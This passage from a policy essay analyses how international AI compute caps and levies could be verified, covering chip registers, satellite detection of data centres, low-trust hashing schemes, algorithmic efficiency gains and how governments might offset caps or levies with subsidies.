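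Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers location tracking relatively straightforward but warns that someone could fake the results. Current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering, and some methods can be fooled from outside the chip, for example with false GPS signals. A government that owned both the chips and the network could fake results more easily than a smuggler could. Location checks may therefore be more useful for export controls than for a treaty, at least until manufacturers make chips more secure. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also warns that some hardware-dependent methods need more research and that no single method is foolproof.

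### Looking for undeclared sites

If a register caught every new chip, inspectors would have to search only for older chips that a country had kept back when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of the count to fail first.

The main physical clue to a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Operators of that size usually install cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, although the chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a small building with this much cooling equipment looks unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can look like a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre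 container.

Joshua Clymer tested a computer program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart rate both ordinary and infrared satellite images as usable within a year. They say the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, so someone would have to investigate further. The list of large sites is manageable, since one estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

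Electricity records narrow the search because data centres use about the same amount of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings don't. But cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and American officials have identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Outsiders would also need the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a site could block.

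Satellite images can also be used to check known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee with the companies' announcements, and finds inconsistencies at both. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, coloured blurs over a building's cooling fans showed that the fans were turning, which helped analysts judge that the building was in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*.

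Estimating the number of chips from the size of a building is harder. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the same power would correspond to 170,000. The estimates differ because Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. An outsider who got the type of chip wrong could be off by a factor of two even with a perfect measurement of the power.

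The same problem affects the detection threshold, because satellites detect a site's cooling rather than its computing power. If a new chip does twice as much work per kilowatt, a 10-megawatt site holds 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 but looks the same from above.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a government-concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They take the million or so chips without a known owner as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound is probably far larger than any real hidden site, since one secret owner would have to hold all of those chips.

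Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Proposed limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 8 years |
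| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 10 months |

A cap at the upper end of the range could probably still work if a country hid a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a cap at the lower end would become almost meaningless.

A government could also spread its hidden chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would require tens of thousands of installations, each visited by technicians, and that no government could be sure they would all keep quiet. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt to advanced AI development, proposes protecting and rewarding technicians who report, and letting the United States and China inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

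The argument is strong if people decide independently. Suppose 2,000 people know about a secret network and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 86%. But a government would choose people it trusted and might threaten their families. If each person's chance fell to 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one report would be about 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer for an AI programme.

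### What the declared chips are running

The number of chips a country has limits how much computing it can do, since each chip can perform only so many operations a day. To check a cap on the chip stock, inspectors only need to count the chips. If the agreement instead limits how much computing goes into one model, they also have to find out how the country divided those operations.

Cloud companies already have much of this information about their customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's use to the American export control office twice a year. They would calculate it as

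FLOP = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 60 days at 40% of their peak. The total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the reported utilisation were 30%, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁵. The bill shows the number of chips and the dates, but utilisation is easier to dispute. The cloud companies would also have to share their data, since a customer could divide its work between several of them.

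The European Union's AI Act already depends on compute figures. It presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how a regulator could check what developers report.

Their most practical suggestion is to calculate the same total in two ways. One uses the hardware, as above. The other uses the model, with a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could then compare both figures with the electricity used.

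However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only above a factor of ten. A developer that used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report slightly less than 10²⁵, and the discrepancy would not prove anything. The developer also supplies most of the information for both calculations, so it could make the results match.

Erben and colleagues consider it technically feasible to get data from cloud companies, which would be a better check. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Regulators might also infer how much computing a model took from how well it performs, though so far this is mostly an idea. Stronger assurance would require chips to record their own activity in a form inspectors could trust, but Erben and colleagues say the technology for this is not available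 yet.

### Six layers of checks

In an agreement between rival states, a company and its national regulator may be on the same side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on AI development that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of what it runs | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
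| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and check that it adds up to the measured total | Inspectors need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
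| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Power meters show why it is useful to combine methods. Suppose inspectors estimate from the readings that a cluster did 100 days' worth of work, but the declared jobs account for only 70. The operator would have to explain the other 30. If the readings could be wrong by 20%, however, 15 days of hidden work might go undetected unless inspectors had a network tap or an engineer told them about it.

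The last three layers are close to ready, because governments have used similar methods for decades. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the three technical layers until there is substantial progress on research and infrastructure. They found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet.

Harack and colleagues sound more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they conclude that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some of these agreements, while others would need major investment. The two reports' conclusions are probably closer than they seem, because an agreement can cover something much simpler than which model a chip is running.

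### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

The technical layers all rely on hardware that is hard for both sides to trust. An American inspector can't be sure what a Chinese-made monitoring chip does, and the operator of a Chinese data centre has good reason to fear that an American-made chip would be used to steal its secrets. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

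Cankaya proposes to avoid the problem by having each side check the other's equipment:

- A simple device copies the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and turns it into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data are.
- The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes. The data centre's owner keeps the original data, and recalculates the hashes to make sure that the device isn't sending out anything else.
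- The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data inside a sealed environment at the data centre.
- Each side's own computer checks the data against the hashes and reruns the work to see whether it gives the declared result. The environment releases a finding only if both computers agree.

The owner can't know which records the inspectors will choose, and can't change a record without changing its hash. An owner who cheats would therefore have to avoid detection in every check.

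False alarms could be a serious problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened 5 million, and a hardware fault spoiled one check in a million, inspectors would face five unexplained mismatches every day. They would need a way to tell these faults from cheating, because anyone caught cheating would blame a hardware fault.

Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware. These figures are design goals rather than forecasts, and the draft asks experts for help with basic questions, including how much secret computing would matter. The goals are therefore little guide to when a system would be ready for use between rivals.

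*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, develops one part of the system, a way to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. Undeclared chips are outside its scope.

Inspectors could know everything about a country's declared data centres and still not know whether it has secret ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a country with a small secret site would still want to use its large, monitored data centres for heavy training, which inspectors might notice. But running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident that nobody was running a forbidden model only if they monitored virtually every cluster capable of it.

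If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is running, they can insist that the owner switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten include this as a fallback. A shutdown is far easier to check, since a cluster that draws no power isn't training anything. But at a rent of $2.00 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner up to $1.75 billion a year, which gives companies a good reason to pay for better ways of checking.

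## How a compute cap can be kept and still fail

Suppose a country may hold at most 1 million H100-equivalents, and its government auctions permits to hold them. Its national AI champion has 200,000 and other companies have 800,000. If the government subsidises every chip the champion buys, the champion can outbid the other companies and might end up with 500,000. The other companies would then have 500,000, and the country would still have 1 million. As with an enforced carbon quota, foreign inspectors don't need to find the subsidy to verify that the country is within its cap.

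Other countries may still care who holds the chips. The champion can now train a model on two and a half times as many chips as before, which matters if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model. A government could also move chips from customer service to weapons research without exceeding the cap.

The total stays fixed only if the cap binds. If the country had just 700,000 chips, a subsidy could add 300,000 more. The closest thing to a detailed cap of this kind is in Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, production of computing power could grow at most fourfold a year, and the United States could have 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The cap would not bind at the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year,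 but Plan A assumes an economic boom in which companies compete fiercely for permits.

### Compute is only an ingredient

A country can keep to a compute cap and still develop the AI capabilities that worry other countries. Chips do little harm by themselves, and the cap limits only compute, while what AI can do also depends on algorithms and data. A cap on carbon emissions doesn't have this problem, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount however efficiently a factory used the fuel. A country that keeps its emissions under the cap has done what the other countries wanted.

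A government can therefore obey the cap and subsidise the other two inputs, algorithms and data. It can fund research on efficient algorithms, recruit foreign researchers, open state archives to developers, or pay experts to write training material. Negotiators of a carbon quota would welcome a steelworks learning to make twice as much steel from each ton of emissions, but getting more capable AI from the same compute works against the purpose of a cap meant to make AI less dangerous.

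Companies would look for such discoveries even without subsidies, because a binding cap makes chips scarce and rewards anyone who can manage with fewer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, considers it plausible that strict caps would push researchers towards innovations that take less compute to develop and suit smaller systems. Banning subsidies for algorithms and data would therefore not solve the problem.

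### Eight times as much in three years

Researchers combine hardware and efficiency in a quantity called effective compute. If a new method achieves the same capability with half the training compute, a developer has in effect twice as much. Under a fixed cap,

effective compute = cap × (yearly efficiency gain)^years

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a country that keeps to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run could train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

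Most measured gains are larger than a factor of 2 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, collects three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5, and the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6.

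In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews these estimates and guesses that the rate is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His guess includes gains from post-training, the further training that a model gets after its initial training on large amounts of data. The highest estimate, 60 times a year, is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, although Ho says its author's overall guess is 20. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year if the training data and the size of the model stay the same.

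| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Effective compute after three years, if the cap is 1 | Years until 1% of today's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Assumed in the example | 2 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 43 | 3.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 216 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60 | 216,000 | 1.1 |

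The last column shows how long a cap might remain effective. If a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and the cap is 10²⁵, the cap would block that model for nearly ten years at the lowest rate and about one year at the highest.

These estimates differ so much partly because they rely on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the yearly gain in compute efficiency would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. Ho dismisses such results as outliers, but the more believable estimates come from the same kind of comparison.

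Another complication is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation lets developers match an existing model with much less compute, but it doesn't help them much to surpass the best one. If nobody could train larger teachers, progress from distillation would probably dwindle. Distillation is unlikely to explain all the high estimates, since Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

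A compute cap would slow AI down even if efficiency kept improving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold if a cap holds training compute constant.

### Would algorithms improve as fast under a cap?

All but the lowest of these rates come from years when compute was growing quickly. If better algorithms depend on more compute, a cap would slow algorithmic progress too.

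The best evidence that they do is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period. Their results, combined with estimates from other studies, explained a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

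Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as models get bigger. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers contributed 352-fold and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale:

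ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Some of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas may be companies getting more out of a few old ones as they add compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but only because developers keep training larger models. It is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. If a cap froze the size of training runs, the 63% growth would stop.

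Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues build a similar link into their forecasting model, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows half as fast if compute does.

This evidence is suggestive, but the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Ho calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since 2023.

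Barnett listed 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and calculated how much compute the original researchers had used. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter took almost no computation, although some of these needed a lot of hardware for short tests. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

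His figures leave out failed experiments and many later tests at larger scale. They also weight every innovation equally, from minor improvements to the Transformer. Among innovations that took significant computation to develop, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in this group will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, an amount that some proposed caps would restrict.

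The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Inventing the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a single machine with eight chips, so even a very strict cap would not have prevented it. But such a cap would have prevented most of the benefit, which came from large models. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would prevent much less, since developers could use every new idea at that scale.

Some progress doesn't need scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several innovations on small models and found that those that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. They expect hardware limits to slow progress but not stop it.

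Better data also helps small models. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), combined training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in models trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. When the two were measured together, the gain was about 1.57-fold a year, close to Gundlach's 1.6. That rate is a plausible guess for initial training if compute stopped growing, and it would let effective compute quadruple in three years.

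Designing a cap around that figure would be risky, however. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Data is also relatively easy for a government to subsidise. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they studied were selections from the same web pages, so those gains can't continue forever, but a government could pay for entirely new data.

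### What a limit on training leaves out

A limit on training runs also misses the computing that happens when people use a model. Reasoning models improve their answers by working on a problem for longer. According to Epoch AI, on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer. A developer could therefore train a model just below the limit and make up for its smaller size by running it longer on each problem. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, replies that running a model long enough to be dangerous might take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That helps only if the monitoring covers running models as well as training them.

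It isn't always clear how much computation went into a training run. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ on training a teacher model, 9 × 10²⁴ on using it to generate training data, and 9 × 10²⁴ on training a new model on that data. Each step is under the limit, but the new model took a total of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho notes that researchers typically count only the last step. An agreement would have to count all three and decide how to treat a teacher model that another company had trained or that existed before the agreement.

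A developer can also split a training run across several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, even if the slow connections between them wasted half their computing power. Inspectors would have to detect this as a violation if the agreement limits the total compute for each model, but it may be legal if the agreement limits each site instead. Better methods for training across distant sites weaken either kind of limit, and Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish them. He suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have and asking internet providers to watch for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

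Consumer chips are less of a worry for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, says that the largest training run spread over distant computers has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. The essay cites Plan A's estimate that someone would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train a leading model, which would be very hard to do secretly.

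But the estimate is for today's algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, training the same model after three years would take only 0.2% to 0.4% of those devices, which is still a great many phones. Plan A also considers the growth in consumer devices a risk. If production were on its way to doubling, governments could limit it with tradeable permits, or manufacturers could redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

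A cap on the number of chips can be kept while total computing power still grows, if the chips become more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI chips it makes for Google than in the second quarter, and each chip was on average about 21% more powerful, so their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A cap on the number of chips would miss the gain per chip, so it makes more sense to count H100-equivalents.

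Even a cap measured in H100-equivalents depends on how negotiators define performance. Suppose the rule rates chips by their peak speed, and ordinary chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice. A government could fund a chip with the same peak speed but faster memory and connections, so that it achieves 60%. A country using the new chips could do 50% more computing than with the same number of ordinary ones and still comply. Negotiators could instead rate chips by how fast they train a standard model, but designers would then optimise for that test.

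### Lower limits, research bans and caps on the whole stock

The obvious response to improving algorithms is to lower the limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring those above 10²², and letting the parties change both thresholds later. They acknowledge that models trained at the 10²⁴ limit will probably be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

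To hold capability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years, which eight H100s could do in about four and a half months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit must fall to 10²¹ over the same period, which one H100 could do in a month, and satellites could not detect a single chip. Lowering the limit postpones the problem but makes the agreement harder to verify every year. The parties would also have to agree on how fast to lower it, and published estimates of progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

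A cap on the country's whole stock of chips avoids many of the problems with defining a training run. It limits the total compute for training, use and experiments, however a developer divides it. If large experiments are important for finding better algorithms, the cap also slows that search. But efficiency can still rise under the cap, and lowering the cap to compensate is painful. If chips last five years and nobody may replace them, the stock shrinks by about a fifth in the first year, which cancels a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency. To cancel a threefold annual gain, the country would have to retire two-thirds of its chips every year.

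Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the field, since a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. That advantage would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

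A research ban may be the only way to keep a strict limit effective for decades, but it loses much of the appeal of a cap, which inspectors can check by counting chips without asking why a country has them. To enforce a research ban, they would have to judge whether a mathematician is working on dangerous AI or on better weather forecasts, which is at least as hard as judging whether a government built a highway to offset its carbon tax.

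Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their algorithms. A company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to race for it. But any secret project could use the discovery too, and *Plan A by AI 2040* endorses the idea only if governments can suppress such projects.

*Introducing Plan A* also accepts that the deal can't last. Once someone can train a dangerous model on university-scale hardware, neither country could be sure the other wasn't hiding a few such machines. The plan is to let capabilities rise under a shared ceiling and finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two. This seems the most realistic use of a compute cap, though whether there is a decade depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve without more compute.

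### The same weakness in a levy

A levy on compute also taxes an input. Suppose a model needs $100 million of compute, and a 20% levy adds $20 million. If the compute needed halves every year, the same model needs $12.5 million of compute after three years, and the levy falls to $2.5 million. Governments would have to raise the rate to 160% to keep the charge at $20 million.

The levy rewards companies for finding more efficient algorithms, as scarcity does under a cap, and a government can subsidise data and researchers under either. Consumer chips and undervalued chip designs would also cause problems for a tax office. A levy also lets companies buy as much compute as they are willing to pay for. At the growth rates above, effective compute could rise nearly 15-fold a year under a levy too small to change what companies buy, compared with threefold under a fixed cap.

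A levy on revenue would not shrink as algorithms improved, because customers would presumably still pay for what the model can do. But it would not cover models that nobody sells.

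## Comparing a levy, a cap and combinations of the two

Better algorithms weaken both a levy and a cap, so the choice between them depends mostly on how well each works when a government cheats or finds a legal way around it. One way to compare them is to work out how little a country could do and still pass inspection.

### The same test for chips and cents

Suppose a country would have 150 units of compute without an agreement and accepts a cap of 100, so it promises to give up 50. Inspectors miss 10% of its chips. If the country has 111 units, the inspectors count 100 and it passes. It has given up 39 of the 50 units it promised, or 78%.

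Suppose the country instead agrees to a levy of 40 cents per chip-hour, which should also bring its compute down to 100, because each cent removes 1.25 units. The government collects the whole levy but returns 30 cents through subsidies that the inspectors don't find. The effective levy is therefore 10 cents, and compute falls only to 137.5. The country passes inspection even though it has delivered 25% of the reduction it promised.

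In general,

share delivered under the cap = 1 − (m/(1 − m)) × K/(B − K)

share delivered under the levy = 1 − h/t

where m is the share of chips that inspectors miss, K is the cap, B is the compute the country would have without an agreement, h is the hidden subsidy and t is the rate of the levy. Neither share can fall below zero.

Other numbers can reverse the ranking. The levy in the table is always high enough to bring compute down to 100 if nobody offsets it. In every row but the last, the government returns three-quarters of the levy undetected.

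| What changes | Cap delivers | Levy delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 25% |
| Compute would have reached only 110 | 0% | 25% |
| Compute would have reached 250 | 93% | 25% |
| Inspectors miss a third of the chips | 0% | 25% |
| Inspectors find and disallow 25 of the 30 cents | 78% | 88% |

A shallow cap fails because the inspectors' error grows with the whole stock, not with the size of the cut. Small promised cuts in carbon emissions are hard to check for the same reason. In this example, the cap does better than the levy only if it requires a cut of more than about 13%. But compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a country that froze its stock at 100 might otherwise have had 250 a year later. If that growth would have continued without the cap, a freeze soon amounts to a deep cut, and a 10% error matters much less.

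A large hidden stock of chips is a more serious problem. Once inspectors miss about 27% of the chips, the cap delivers 25% of the promised reduction, the same as the levy. Epoch AI estimates, at the median, that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If inspectors missed that share, a country with a cap of 100 could reach 150. If they missed about a fifth, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the cap would still deliver half of the promised reduction.

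How much a hidden stock of fixed size matters depends on the size of the cap. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cancel a fifth of a promised cut from 1.5 million to 1 million, but all of a promised cut from 300,000 to 200,000.

The 10% error also depends on inspectors being able to see factory records and enter data centres. Without that access, they would rely on outside estimates, most of which span about a factor of two. A country with 140 could then plausibly pass for one with 100, even though it had delivered only 20% of what it promised. So the cap beats the levy in this test only if governments give inspectors that access.

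The levy's effectiveness depends on how much of the subsidy inspectors find and whether the agreement lets them object to it. The levy matches the cap's 78% if the government returns no more than about 9 of the 40 cents undetected. But if the agreement covers only the statutory rate, the levy delivers only 25%, even if the government publishes the whole subsidy.

Verifying a levy on compute requires a count of chips, just as verifying a cap does. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips that run 71% of the time. A levy of 40 cents for each hour a chip runs should bring in about $2.5 billion a year. If inspectors undercount the chips by a tenth, they expect only $2.2 billion, so the tax office can let every company off a tenth of its bill without the revenue looking too low. If the government also gives companies a subsidy of 30 cents per chip-hour, the effective levy falls to 6 cents, or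 15% of the promised rate. Inspectors of a levy therefore have to do everything that inspectors of a cap do, and also check the government's budget for subsidies that offset the levy.

Hidden chips can do less harm under a levy than under a cap. A company that hides a few chips avoids the tax on them, but if it would still pay the tax of 40 cents an hour on the next chip it buys, hiding those few gives it no reason to buy more. Under a binding cap, each hidden chip adds to the total number the company uses.

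### Charging the country instead of the company

In 1992 Hoel modelled a tax on countries, which avoids the subsidy problem. As Copeland explains, an international agency would charge each country for its total emissions and return the revenue by a fixed formula. A government could still offer subsidies, but they would not reduce the country's charge.

For AI, this would mean that a government owes dues for every H100-equivalent in its country. At 40 cents an hour and 71% use, the dues come to about $2,500 per chip each year. If a government helped its national champion buy 100,000 more chips, it would owe another $250 million every year. The dues would also cover government laboratories, for which an ordinary levy only moves money between ministries.

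The dues need to cover only the damage done abroad, because a government that serves its own residents already takes the damage at home into account. In the carbon example, a ton does 10 of damage at home and 40 abroad, so the dues should be 40. The government would then want its firms to face the full price of 50, and it would have no reason to undo a domestic tax at that level.

Dues also do well in the error test. If inspectors miss a tenth of every addition to the stock, the dues work like a levy of 36 cents and deliver 90% of what was promised. If inspectors miss a third, the dues still deliver 67%, while the cap delivers nothing.

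The formula for returning the money needs care, however. If the United States and China were the only members and each received half of the fund, each would get back half of any extra dues it paid, so an extra chip would cost it only $1,250 a year. To correct for this, the members could double the dues or fix each refund in dollars before anyone knows how many chips the countries will have.

Copeland thinks such a tax is unlikely to be politically feasible, and Hoel himself expected resistance to an international tax agency. The United States may have around 11 million H100-equivalents, on which it would owe about $27 billion a year before refunds, several times the regular budget of the United Nations. The 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, would add $5 billion a year.

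A government could also decide that more AI is worth the levy. At $2,500 a year, it is small compared with the cost of the chips and little to pay for a military advantage. Other members could easily see that a government hadn't paid, but could not easily make it pay. The agency could withhold refunds. This would work on countries that expect to receive more than they pay, but those are probably not the countries with the most chips.

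### Collecting at the factory

Governments could get a similar result without a new agency if the country that makes the chips collected the levy. If Taiwan charged $6,000 on a $30,000 chip and kept the money, the American government could still refund the buyer, but it would have to take the $6,000 from its own budget. Under a national levy, it would only be returning money it had collected.

In Copeland's model, a country is tempted to offset the tax with a subsidy because the tax stays in the country. Sending the tax abroad removes this temptation, because the country then pays $6,000 for each extra chip. If a company wouldn't buy the chip at that price, subsidizing the purchase wastes the country's money.

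A factory levy also has two practical advantages. There are few factories to watch, and smugglers can't avoid the tax because someone has paid it before the chip leaves the factory.

But China increasingly makes its own chips. A levy on them would go to the Chinese treasury, which could refund it. China would then have an ordinary national levy while the United States paid a foreign one, which the United States seems unlikely to accept. The governments of chip-making countries could also subsidise their manufacturers to win orders from each other. The levy would miss every chip already in use. And if chip-making countries shared the revenue with buyers' governments in proportion to their purchases, those governments could afford the refunds again.

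### What trade rules could do

Copeland looks for remedies in existing trade rules on subsidies. One is the countervailing duty, a tariff that an importing country may charge to offset a foreign subsidy. Under a carbon agreement, such duties make more sense than usual, because they protect the climate as well as domestic producers. But they can't fully undo the subsidy, even when they match it.

Suppose a government subsidises an exported good by 4 per unit produced. For every 1 that the price rises, producers make 2 more units, while home buyers and foreign importers each buy 1 fewer. Without a duty, the market price falls by 2, so producers receive 2 more per unit including the subsidy and make 4 more units. If the importing country charges a duty of 4 per unit, the market price falls by 3, so producers receive 1 more than they did before the subsidy and make 2 more units. Exports fall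 by 1, but home buyers take 3 more because of the lower price. The duty only halves the extra output because the subsidy applies to everything the producers make, while the duty applies just to what they export.

The second remedy is a promise to keep a market as open as a tariff cut made it. Copeland shows how a government can get round the promise by subsidising consumers as well as producers, so that consumers buy the extra output and imports stay the same. In AI, a government could give data centres cheap power and give their customers vouchers. Foreign cloud companies would sell as much as before, and the country would use more computing. The promise would still help, since the government would have to pay for two subsidies instead of one.

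Trade rules have an even larger gap for computing. Countervailing duties apply to goods, and a chatbot's answer is a service. Much of the computing that matters most, such as military programmes and developers' use of their own unreleased models, is never traded, so no foreign company loses a sale and there is no market access to defend. Copeland notes that something untraded can go into a traded product, which gives trade rules a little indirect influence. If subsidised computing helped design an exported car, an importing country could try to charge a duty, but it would have to work out how much of the car's price was due to the computing.

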